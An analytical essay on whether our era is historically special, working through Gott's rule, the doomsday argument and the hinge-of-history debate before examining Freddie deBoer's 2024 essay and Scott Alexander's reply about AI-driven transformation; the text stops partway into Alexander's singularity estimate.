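# Temporal Copernicanism: Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander on whether our era is special

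## Earlier arguments about whether one's own time is special

Temporal Copernicanism is the view that people should assume they do not live in a particularly important period of history. The essayist Freddie deBoer argued for it in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* in September 2024, mainly against predictions that artificial intelligence will soon transform the world. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied the same month in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that deBoer measures history in years when he should measure it in people or technological progress.

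Astrophysicists and philosophers had by then been arguing over related questions for about forty years, and much of their disagreement was about priors. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. Evidence multiplies the odds of the claim by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) and sees evidence ten times more probable if the claim is true ends at odds of 10 to 99, or about 9%. A low prior therefore raises the amount of evidence a person should ask for, but it doesn't refute the claim.

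In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the starting assumption that we do not observe the universe from a privileged position. Edwin Hubble found galaxies receding from Earth at about the same rate in every direction. Cosmologists concluded that observers in every galaxy see the same thing, not that our own galaxy is at the centre of an explosion. In *A grim reckoning*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1997) explains that the principle works so well because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is more likely to be in an ordinary one. Gott thought the same was true of moments in time.

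### Gott's rule and Lindy's law

Gott first tried the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. Nothing connected the date of his holiday with the wall's construction or its fall, so he treated his visit as a random moment in the wall's life. That gave a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of its life. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the life has passed and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past, and by the end it is a third as long. Gott told a friend there was a 50% chance that the wall would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later.

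The version Gott published in *Nature* in 1993 uses 95% instead. If a process lasts T years and the present falls at a random point in it, there is a 95% probability that the present lies between T/40 and 39T/40, which excludes the first and last 2.5%. The future is 39 times as long as the past at T/40 and 1/39 as long at 39T/40. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so with 95% probability it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

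This is a range for how long the species lasts. The derivation has no bearing on whether any of those years will be eventful or whether one century matters more than another.

Gott considered eventful times separately. He argued that a typical person should expect to live in a century with many interesting discoveries, because people make discoveries and most people live when the population is high. But he found it improbable that one would live in the very century when a discovery guarantees the species a billion-year future, since nearly everyone in such a history would live after that century.

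The 50% point of Gott's rule is close to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will, on average, last about as long again as it has lasted so far. *The Lindy Effect*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2023), explains the connection. If the present is equally likely to fall in either half of a process's life, the process has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. It has a 1/3 chance of reaching three times its present age, a 1/4 chance of reaching four times, and so on. "On average" has to mean the median here, because the mean of that distribution is infinite.

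The rule has a decent record. Gott applied it to the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows running on the day his paper appeared, and Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the 95% range. But Ord also shows that this proves little. An estimate that every living person has as many years left as they have already lived would be perfectly calibrated, because across people of all ages it would be too high half the time and too low half the time. Yet it would be far too low for an infant and far too high for a ninety-year-old.

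In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) objects to Gott's derivation itself. If someone picks a process that is under way from a huge collection with random starting dates, without looking at its age, Gott's fractions hold whatever one believes about lifespans, but there is no age to multiply by 39. Once the age is known, the process should be compared with others of exactly that age. The forecast for those comes from the prior over total lifespans, after removing every lifespan that is already too short. If a process always lasts 100 years and this one is 30 years old, it has 70 left, even if it was observed at a random moment.

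Caves's best example is the Chicago White Sox, who by 1996 had not won a World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning one by 2005. If every major-league club had an equal chance each year, theirs would have been 26%. They won in 2005. Caves concludes that the rule suits only processes with no identifiable time scale, and Ord likewise warns that Gott's case for it depends on knowing nothing else about the process.

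### The doomsday argument

Gott's rule treats a moment as a random draw from a span of years, whereas the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie treated a person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Their doomsday argument is that a short human future is more likely than we would otherwise think, because a long one would make us unusually early among all humans.

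Suppose someone thinks, on general grounds, that there is a 1% chance that 200 billion people will ever live and a 99% chance that 200 trillion will. Roughly 117 billion people have been born so far, so this person's birth rank is about 117 billion. The chance of having that exact rank is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. The rank is therefore 1,000 times more probable under the smaller total, and the prior odds of 1 to 99 become 1,000 to 99. This raises the probability of the smaller total from 1% to about 91%, even though the person has learned nothing new about wars, asteroids or epidemics.

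This calculation rests on the self-sampling assumption, formulated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all actual observers in your reference class. It is a form of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that you exist as a particular observer at a particular place and time. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) believes that most people who study the subject accept some form of self-sampling but disagree about whether to add the self-indication assumption, that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

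Adding self-indication cancels the doomsday shift exactly. The larger total contains 1,000 times as many people, so existing at all multiplies its odds by 1,000. Learning the birth rank then divides them by 1,000, which returns the probability of the smaller total to 1%. MacAskill accepts self-indication partly because it neutralises the argument. But it has an awkward consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with the example of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts self-indication would tell them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories.

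A different difficulty with self-sampling is that the arithmetic doesn't determine the reference class, the set of times or people from which one treats oneself as a random draw. Gott's rule gives *Homo sapiens* 5,100 to 7.8 million more years if we count from the origin of the species. If we count from the beginnings of farming, say 10,000 years ago, it gives agricultural civilisation about 260 to 390,000 more years. If we count from the Industrial Revolution, some 250 years ago, it gives industrial civilisation between 6 and just under 10,000 more years. These ranges don't strictly contradict each other, since they concern different processes, but a person who wants to know whether the present is unusual has to decide which process they are a random observer of.

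The choice of reference class also changes what the doomsday argument's conclusion means. If only *Homo sapiens* counts, the 91% is a probability that few *Homo sapiens* will ever live, either because we go extinct or because something else descends from us and takes our place. Gott asked readers who expected intelligent machines to succeed humanity why they were not machines themselves. That question is relevant only if machines belong in the class. A defender can reply that most sensible classes still produce some shift towards the smaller total, but this leaves open how big the shift is and what would be ending.

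### The hinge of history

Even a sound doomsday argument would not show that the present is important. That claim comes from another line of thought, which the philosopher Derek Parfit started almost in passing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". His brief reasons were that the world had never changed so fast, that the coming period would be humanity's "most dangerous and decisive", and that if people acted wisely their descendants could spread through the galaxy.

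Parfit's few sentences conflate three senses in which a time can be special: great change, great danger, and great influence over the long-run future. These often occur together, but they don't have to. If the risk of extinction were high and nobody could reduce it, the time would be dangerous but nobody would have much influence. The Philadelphia Convention of 1787, which drafted the American constitution, may have given its delegates enormous influence without endangering humanity. Change can also reduce influence, because long-range plans are harder to make when technology keeps changing. The 2024 exchange moves between these senses, since Alexander's "singularity" is a claim about change and his "apocalypse" is a claim about danger.

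MacAskill settled on influence because he wanted to know whether people who care about the long-run future should spend their money now or invest it for later. At a 5% real return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now needs a good reason, and living at the hinge of history would be one. He therefore measures a time's influence by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. Under this definition, influence depends partly on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have redirected the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, had little influence despite living at a pivotal time.

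MacAskill tests the hypothesis that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. Under self-sampling, if n people will ever live, the prior probability of being among the m most influential is m/n, just as the chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. With a hundred trillion people to come, the prior for being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, he calculates a prior of 1 in a million trillion.

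People rightly believe improbable things all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, and nobody doubts their eyes when they see one. But a deck that comes out in perfect order, suit by suit, points to a rival explanation, namely that nobody shuffled it. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in this way, and the rival explanation is bad reasoning. People see the importance of their own time more vividly than that of others. His example is Li Si, an adviser to the ancient Chinese state of Qin, who urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in ten thousand ages". (Qin did go on to unify China, so it is not the cleanest example of misplaced excitement.)

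Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about ten million. MacAskill compares this with a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, which gives a ratio of around 3. The case for the hinge consists mostly of informal arguments about future technology, such as the claims that people can now destroy themselves and have not yet learned not to, or that whoever controls the first superhuman AI could fix the values of civilisation for good. He doubts that such arguments could be strong enough evidence. An earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), includes a rough calculation. If one ordinary century in a hundred would have looked like the hinge to people living in it, then the fact that ours looks like the hinge raises the odds by a factor of 100 at most. His final probability that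 this century is the most influential ever was between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up".

#### Ord's prior

Ord replied in a comment under the 2019 post that the conclusion depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior was the wrong one. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, so the chance that a given century is the decisive one should shrink the further off that century is. Ord illustrated this with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule assumes that an event has a constant but unknown chance of occurring in each period, and that every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. After n periods without the event, the probability that it occurs in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord prefers a variant that roughly halves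 the figure.

Ord then measured history in lives instead of centuries. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by this measure the coming century is roughly a twentieth of human history so far. This raises the prior for a decisive event this century to about 5%, or 2.5% on the variant. The three ways of counting that Alexander used in 2024 are loosely based on this argument.

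Ord mentions in passing that Gott's rule leads to the same kind of prior. Treating the present as a random point in humanity's lifespan gives a chance of a few per cent that humanity will end within the next twentieth of that lifespan, whereas the chance of being among the most influential people is one in many millions if one treats oneself as a random person in a vast future. Both arguments are Copernican, so anyone who says that "the Copernican principle" makes a special present improbable needs to specify which one they mean.

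MacAskill had several objections to using Laplace's rule. The first person ever to live would give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person of all time, even if they expected billions to follow. The answer also depends on the starting date, and the probabilities don't sum to 1. In a world that will contain exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential sum to 3/4, though one of them has to be.

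Ord replied that he would not use Laplace's rule for superlatives like strength when the total population is known, but would use it for events whose early occurrence rules out later ones. This distinction looks right, and it shows where he and MacAskill disagree. Laplace's rule is reasonable for estimating when something first happens, and MacAskill's uniform prior is reasonable for estimating who ranks highest. But a century in which humanity dies out or locks in its values is a plausible candidate for the most influential one, so a tiny prior that a given century is the most influential seems to require a tiny prior that such an event happens in it. Ord found that suspicious. MacAskill granted that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but thought Ord's prior favoured them far too much. In the 2020 paper he set the proposal aside as a red herring.

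#### Mogensen's reply

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen resolves part of this problem in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022; published in *Analysis* in 2023). MacAskill's hypothesis assumes that an enormous number of people will follow us, yet those who believe we live at the hinge mostly do so because they think humanity might not survive. On MacAskill's wording, someone certain of living at the hinge would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, since the hypothesis already guarantees a long future, so this wording can't be what Parfit meant.

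MacAskill's tiny prior does not follow if his argument is repaired in the obvious way, by assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which leaves room for an early end. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions. By self-sampling, the chance of being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N. This can be very different from one divided by the expected value of N. If N is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000,000, the expected value of 1/N is about 1 in 2, while one divided by the expected value of N is about 1 in 500,000. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. The prior is then at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's 1 in a million trillion.

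One in 77,000 is still small, but it is the chance for a single individual. On the same supposition, there is at least a 10% chance that the most influential person from now on is already alive, because nobody would come afterwards if humanity died out. A low prior on living at the hinge of history therefore depends on confidence that humanity will survive, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

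MacAskill's other argument, which does not use this prior, is that future people should be able to do more good with the same resources than we can, because knowledge and moral understanding have grown for centuries and will probably keep growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, knew nothing of how long humanity might last, and thought slavery and torture were part of the natural order. Anyone today would rather that person had passed their money down to us than spent it on improving the far future.

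Mogensen doubts the argument for several reasons. It requires that we are more influential than everyone before us, which self-sampling itself makes improbable. The line between spending and investing is also blurred. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. The most damaging objection is that MacAskill tracks only the value of spending, while someone deciding whether to spend or save needs to know which does more good now. If the value of saving has risen as fast as the value of spending over the past four centuries, the upward trend gives no reason to wait. MacAskill's observation about 1600 is hard to deny, but it does not settle whether to spend or save.

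Our era's rate of change is much less disputed than its influence. The world economy grows at around 3.5% a year. MacAskill points out that even 2% annual growth, sustained for 10,000 years, would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth near the present rate must be temporary. He considers this the strongest argument on Parfit's side, because a civilisation that invents things quickly is more likely to make the inventions that decide its future. He still sees little reason to favour this century over the next several. But he calls the present "certainly highly distinctive" in its rate of growth, and he does not use a prior about random moments to doubt this.

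## September 2024: deBoer's case against a special present

DeBoer's essay began as a comment on the historian Daniel Immerwahr's review of *Nexus*, Yuval Noah Harari's book about information technology and the dangers of AI. Harari is an Israeli historian whose *Sapiens* has sold more than 25 million copies. The Atlantic had published the review online by 8 September 2024 as *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (Immerwahr, 2024), and printed it in the October issue as *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari*. DeBoer's essay had appeared by 10 September, when Alexander's reply went out by email, judging by the copy that John Clark (2024) forwarded to a mailing list.

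Immerwahr and deBoer criticize Harari for different reasons. According to the abstract of The Atlantic's review, Immerwahr faults Harari for offering no specific solutions and not actively opposing AI development, and suggests antitrust measures and stricter regulation. DeBoer thinks there is little to be alarmed about. He calls Harari a charlatan who keeps announcing changes that will alter humanity, in terms too vague to be proved wrong. He also ridicules the idea that systems used mainly for mediocre student essays and fantasy-football logos will cause the most consequential revolution in the planet's history. He lists others who "routinely violate" the Temporal Copernican Principle, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Alexander.

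DeBoer argues from the length of human history, from psychology and from the slowing of growth. He mixes these arguments together over a few paragraphs, but any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

### A hundred years in 300,000

DeBoer puts the age of modern humans at about 250,000 years and supposes, conservatively, that they will last another 50,000. He calculates that if Harari lives to 100, his life will cover 0.33% of human existence, and thinks it is a very bad assumption that this particular 0.33% is special. Alexander noted in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the decimal point is in the wrong place. A hundred years out of 300,000 is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000. The correct figure helps deBoer's case, since it makes a special lifetime look ten times less likely.

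DeBoer asks for the odds that Harari's life overlaps with the most important period in human history, and then for the odds that it overlaps with "a particularly important period" at all, which is a weaker claim. Only one century can be the most important, so if we divide human history into 3,000 centuries and treat a life as filling one of them, the chance is 1 in 3,000, or 0.033%. If five centuries are particularly important, the chance is 5 in 3,000, or 0.17%. One of deBoer's readers commented that recorded history contains no uneventful century, and counting all fifty or so of those as important gives 1.7%. If we drop the assumption that a life fills exactly one century, the chance for a single special century roughly doubles, because a 100-year life can overlap it by beginning at any point in a 200-year window. The 0.033% applies to the stronger claim, but the principle deBoer goes on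 to state is about the weaker one.

All of these numbers are still small, and they depend on deBoer's unstated premise that important events are equally likely in any century. Alexander accepts this for asteroid strikes, which happen regardless of what people do. It is much less plausible for inventions, wars or environmental damage. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*, part of a series on transformative AI, gives a rough illustration from Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*. The book starts in 4 million BC, yet 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky concedes that such books may favour the recent past, but the bias would have to be extraordinary to put 85% of the pages in about 0.01% of the time if discoveries were spread evenly.

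A more radical objection is that being typical in time, unlike being typical in space, can never be well defined. *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019) defends this view. Choosing a context, such as the lifetime of the Sun, makes the idea more precise, but it remains vague and restricted. The paper adds that this doesn't make us atypical. DeBoer's context is the lifespan of the species, and a commenter under his essay asked why it should be that one.

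The same commenter compared deBoer's reasoning to estimating a flight's chance of crashing from the general rate, about one aircraft lost per ten million departures, while ignoring that a wing has just come off. The general rate was a good estimate at boarding, but it no longer applies, because planes that lose a wing almost never land safely. The missing wing outweighs odds of ten million to one, which are far longer than deBoer's 3,000 to one, so a low prior alone can't support much of the argument once there is specific evidence to consider.

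The commenter compared the missing wing to the invention of nuclear weapons, which allow people to destroy civilisation in an hour. The comparison seems too strong, because a plane without a wing is already crashing, while civilisation has survived with these weapons since 1945. But nobody before the twentieth century had such weapons, and estimates of the present danger should take that into account instead of treating this century as a random draw from 3,000 centuries.

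### Overrating one's own time

DeBoer adds that we should be even more sceptical because people naturally overestimate the importance of their own time. He argues that we think we are special because everything we know reaches us through our own consciousness, and he believes the same tendency helped people to put the Earth at the centre of the universe. He calls this "presentism and chauvinism" nearly universal, and suggests that the people on his list may need to believe their times are important because they want to be important themselves.

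This is plausible, but deBoer doesn't measure how strong the bias is. The evidence consists of examples, such as MacAskill's story of Li Si and one from Armus's *An Embarrassing Confession*. Armus studies seventeenth-century British philosophy and considers seventeenth-century Britain one of the most important places and periods in history. On this view, importance is "a relation between a period and the observer doing the ranking". The example suggests that people overrate whichever period they know best, which for most people is their own.

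Armus thinks there is also a strong bias the other way, towards expecting things to stay as they are. The main example is John Maynard Keynes's description of a Londoner on the eve of the First World War, who ordered goods from around the world by telephone while drinking tea in bed. The Londoner regarded this as "normal, certain, and permanent", and it collapsed in 1914. Karnofsky describes a similar habit in thinking about the economy. On a logarithmic chart that starts in 1950, world output is close to a straight line, so more of the same looks natural. If the chart starts in 5000 BC, the line gets steeper and steeper. He thinks almost all news and analysis assumes the steady growth of the first chart.

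These biases can coexist in one person. Someone may believe that this year's election is the most important ever and also assume that their grandchildren will live much as they do. Forecasts of transformative AI appeal to the wish to live in important times, but believing them also means accepting that ordinary life will change beyond recognition, which most people find hard. Nobody in the exchange shows which effect is larger. Keynes's Londoner is a literary figure, so he is no better evidence than Li Si.

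Suppose deBoer is right about the direction of the bias anyway. If people in every century believed that theirs was special, the belief would be as common in ordinary centuries as in special ones. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, and a prior of 1 in 3,000 would not change. If 90% of people in special centuries believed it and only 30% of people in ordinary ones did, the ratio would be 3, and the probability would rise to about 1 in 1,000. So a bias can make the belief worthless as evidence, but it can't push the probability below the prior. DeBoer's "even more skeptical" is right as a warning to anyone who was counting the belief itself as evidence.

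A bias also doesn't discredit evidence that is independent of people's feelings. A hypochondriac's worry is a poor guide to whether they are ill, but a scan of their lungs is as informative as a scan of anyone else's. But AI forecasters choose which trends to extrapolate and how far, and a wish to live in important times could affect those choices. This is a reason to check their work closely, but it doesn't establish whether their forecasts are right.

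### Growth since 1970

Only one of deBoer's arguments, that growth has slowed, concerns what the present is actually like. He complains about charts of technology or output that stay flat for 10,000 years and shoot up in the 1800s, because their scale hides what has happened lately. He says growth fell sharply about fifty years ago. Electrification, sanitation, germ theory, motor vehicles and flight all came between about 1830 and 1970, and he considers them immensely more consequential than the iPhone.

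The details are in his follow-up, written after Alexander had replied with estimates of how much productivity growth was recent. There deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, relies on Robert Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, which he credits with the best account of the divide between the century from 1870 to 1970 and the decades since. He points out that Sputnik and Apollo 17 were fifteen years apart, and so were the first iPhone and the iPhone 14. He also imagines taking an American from 1910 to 1960, and another from 1960 to 2010. These are some of the differences they would find:

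| United States, figures from deBoer | 1910s | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with plumbing and electricity | Few | Almost all | Almost all |
| Everyday transport | Horse and cart | Car (over 80% of households) | Car (90% of households) |
| Households with a telephone | 10% | 90% | Almost all |
| Babies dying in their first year | About 15% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Life expectancy, men | 45–50 | Over 65 | About 76 |
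| Life expectancy, women | 50–55 | About 73 | 81 |

The first traveller would find daily life transformed, while the second would recognise most of what was in the house. But part of this contrast comes from the choice of measures. Once nearly every home has plumbing, that row of the table can't show much further progress, whatever else people invent. DeBoer acknowledges these ceiling effects but replies that lived experience still changed less in the second period. Infant mortality fell by about 12 percentage points in the first fifty years and only 2 in the second, but the proportional falls were similar, at 83% and 77%. The table is good evidence that the material conditions of American homes changed much faster before 1960 than after, but weaker evidence of a general slowdown.

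If there was a general slowdown, it is a problem for anyone who predicts a transformation by extending a smooth exponential curve. DeBoer reasonably asks why growth that has already slowed shouldn't slow further. But he is comparing the last fifty years with the hundred before them, which were among the strangest in human history.

The slowdown argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from duration. The 140 years from 1830 to 1970 are less than 0.05% of deBoer's 300,000. Someone applying the Temporal Copernican Principle in 1870 would have concluded that they were almost certainly not living in a particularly important time, and by deBoer's account of history they would have been wrong. He objects to Alexander that people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s would have had just as much cause as we do to think their times extraordinary. For the 1860s and 1910s, at least, his account implies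 that they were right. It also implies that everyone alive today who was born before 1970 has lived during part of a particularly important period, which he thought so improbable in Harari's case.

#### Why even 2% can't last

Growth since 1970 may have been slow by the standards of the preceding century, but Karnofsky argues that it is still far too fast to be normal. Like MacAskill, he compares the output that 2% annual growth would produce with the number of atoms in the galaxy, but he uses a period of 8,200 years. Output would then be roughly 3 × 10^70 times today's, and each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

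If that is impossible, the economy can grow at this century's rate for at most about 82 more centuries, unless long collapses allow repeated recoveries. Karnofsky concludes that ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. DeBoer's timeline covers 3,000 centuries, so this would put ours in the top 3% for growth.

One reply is that wealth needn't consist of matter, since people might come to value new experiences or works of art ever more highly. Karnofsky tests this idea with an extreme case in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person enjoying a year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that value in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have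 to be about 20 billion times better still. He grants that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but asks why we should expect a trend only a couple of hundred years old to last another 10,000.

Other readers accepted the limit but didn't see why it should matter now. Karnofsky answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that a few thousand years is short compared with the billions that our civilisation might last. That is a fair reason to call our era unusual, but it doesn't show that anything dramatic will happen soon. If fast growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance that it ends in this one would be about 1.2%, which is nearly forty times deBoer's 0.033% but still low.

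Karnofsky sees three ways for fast growth to end: stagnation, an explosion of even faster growth that soon hits the limits, or collapse. The slowdown deBoer describes could be the start of stagnation. Karnofsky thinks stagnation is not the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over the long run. He cites a model by David Roodman, fitted to past output, that implies infinite growth this century. Nobody takes the infinity literally, and Karnofsky notes that researchers dispute whether Roodman fitted the right kind of curve. He and deBoer agree that the present rate won't continue, but they disagree about whether the last fifty years or the last several thousand are the better guide to what replaces it.

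### Extraordinary evidence

DeBoer says a special present would be "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence", not that it is impossible. By his own numbers, going from 1 in 3,000 to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3,000, or about 600 if there are five special centuries. Both are demanding, but far below the ten million that MacAskill's much lower prior required.

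Yet deBoer ends by saying that people in 25, 50 or 500 years will "almost certainly" not look back on the 2020s, or the first half of the century, as a key inflection point. To be that confident, he has to judge the evidence for an inflection point to be weak. In the essay he cites the slowdown and mocks some of what people used chatbots for in 2024, but he doesn't work through any particular argument for expecting AI to be transformative. In the follow-up he restates the principle, saying that we are "definitionally more likely" to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones. That is true if "ordinary" means "most common", but it only establishes a probability above one half.

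The follow-up also suggests that deBoer has a very demanding standard for "special". He expects gene editing to "fundamentally transform many elements of human life" within a hundred years, and can easily imagine a significant share of humanity spending nearly all its time in virtual reality within a decade or two. But he rules out free energy, eternal life and AI that lifts people out of the material world. Someone could agree with all of that and still expect historians to treat this century as a turning point.

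## September 2024: Alexander's reply, counting by years, people or progress

Alexander begins *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* by checking deBoer's rule against past disasters and near-disasters. If extreme events fell evenly across 300,000 years, hardly any would fall within the life of someone alive today. Yet Alexander thinks humanity probably came closest to annihilating itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. DeBoer was a small child then. Alexander also puts the biggest climate shock of the past 300,000 years in deBoer's lifetime, and jokes that these "three-in-a-thousand coincidences" keep adding up. (With deBoer's decimal point corrected, each is a 1-in-3,000 coincidence.)

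Alexander qualifies both examples in footnotes. He allows that the Cuban Missile Crisis may have been worse than the Petrov incident. The crisis was also recent, but it happened in 1962, before deBoer was born. Alexander calls the Toba supervolcano "over-rated". Russell Standish, who read the emailed version of *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* on a mailing list, disagreed because the eruption, about 70,000 years ago, seems to have nearly driven humans extinct. The emailed version used "annihilation" where the current one uses "self-annihilation", which excludes volcanoes from the comparison.

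The climate example is weaker. Alexander admits that a warming about 130,000 years ago was larger, though it took several thousand years, and that he may be "cheating" by not defining a shock. He then claims only that ours is the biggest climate shock of the past few millennia. Because of the ice ages, Standish would limit the comparison to at most the past 10,000 years.

A nuclear war in 1983 also probably would not have killed everyone. In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%, or about 1 in 1,000 overall. He noted that current nuclear winter researchers don't expect it to cause extinction, and that somewhere like New Zealand might keep an industrial society going.

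Even so, the examples support Alexander's main point that new weapons and environmental disasters were more likely in the twentieth century than between 184,500 and 184,400 BC. But he chose the examples knowing when they happened, and because both result from industrialisation, they are closer to one coincidence than two.

### Three clocks

Alexander's alternative can be understood as a choice between measuring history in years, people or progress. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening in every unit. The chance that it happens in your lifetime then depends on which unit you use.

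Alexander counts by years for asteroid strikes, as deBoer does, and puts the chance that the biggest strike in human history falls in a given 100-year life at about 0.03%. But he counts by people for the birth of the greatest playwright, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. DeBoer had cited the 7% figure to show that people exaggerate how much of humanity is alive today. Alexander adds that because a life spans many years, about 10% of all humans will have overlapped with deBoer's life by the time he dies.

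For inventions and their consequences, including nuclear weapons, global warming and the singularity, Alexander measures time by technological and economic progress, so a Stone Age century counts for almost nothing compared with a century in which people invent a great deal.

Alexander's count by people resembles Ord's proposal, in the comments under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, to measure history in lives. A reader there pointed out that counting years lived instead of lives would raise the present's share of history from Ord's estimate of a twentieth to between a fourteenth and a seventh. Counting by progress seems to be Alexander's own addition. It isn't independent of counting by people, since, as Standish remarked, more people tend to produce more technology.

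### How much progress fits into one life

Alexander tries several measures of progress. World GDP, adjusted for inflation, was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now, so two-thirds of the increase came during his life. But this measure favours recent events too much. Alexander imagines that the Agricultural Revolution raised a harvest from 10 bushels to 100, and that a new tractor raises it from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds more bushels, but nobody would call it the bigger advance. He therefore prefers logarithms, which count each doubling equally, and estimates that 20% of log GDP growth happened in deBoer's lifetime.

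The 20% figure depends on where the count starts. GDP tripled during deBoer's life. If that tripling is a fifth of all growth on a logarithmic scale, total growth is five triplings, or 243-fold, which implies a starting GDP of about $0.5 trillion. That is far too high for the Stone Age, when two million people living on $500 a year each would have produced $1 billion. Growth from $1 billion to $120 trillion is 120,000-fold, and one tripling is only about 9% of that on the same scale.

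Estimates of long-run output give a similar answer. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models two million years of world output as three eras, each with its own rate of growth. These are the results from the model he prefers:

| Era | Time for output to double | Began to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
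| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The industrial figures look odd because in Hanson's model the Industrial Revolution is a very slow transition that was still under way when he wrote. Output was actually doubling about every 15 years by then. The prehistoric figures are rough because they come from population estimates, but the eras add up to about 26 doublings. A tripling is 1.6 doublings, so deBoer's lifetime contains about 6% of the growth since two million BC, or 9% of the growth since farming took over. Alexander's 243-fold increase is about eight doublings, fewer than Hanson attributes to industry alone. Alexander's 20% therefore seems to leave out most of the growth before industry, including the Agricultural Revolution, which he later uses as a precedent.

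To answer deBoer's objection that growth has slowed, Alexander also does the calculation with total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital). From "eyeballing" a paper, he estimates that 35% of the absolute increase and 15% of the log increase came in deBoer's lifetime. On this approach, a year of slower growth still counts towards total progress, but counts for less.

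These figures are less reliable than the ones for GDP because long productivity series don't go back very far. *Total Factor Productivity in Advanced Countries*, by Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, uses a database that starts in 1890, after both of the revolutions Alexander counts. If he used a series like that, his 15% is a share of modern progress only.

Together, the 35% and the 15% also imply that productivity rose by nearly half during deBoer's life. This looks too high for the United States. FRED's index *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for United States* rose by 46% between 1960 and 2021, and deBoer was born about twenty years after 1960.

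| Measure of progress | Counted from | Share in deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, absolute (Alexander) | Near zero | 66% |
| Productivity, absolute (Alexander) | Not stated | 35% |
| GDP, log (Alexander) | About $0.5 trillion, by implication | 20% |
| Productivity, log (Alexander) | Not stated | 15% |
| GDP, log | $1 billion, for illustration | 9% |
| Output, log (from Hanson's eras) | Start of farming's dominance | 9% |
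| Output, log (from Hanson's eras) | 2 million BC | 6% |

Alexander settles on a 15% prior that the most exciting advance in history so far happened in deBoer's lifetime. He called this "a conservative number" in the email and calls it his "best guess" in the current version. The estimate from the long-run data is much lower, at 6% to 9%, though Alexander warns in a footnote that framing the question differently can change his results by a factor of two or three.

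### From 15% to a 30% chance of a singularity

Alexander follows Hanson in defining the singularity as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Since there have been two such changes, he doubles 15% and gets a prior of about 30% that another happens in one's lifetime. As a check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago.

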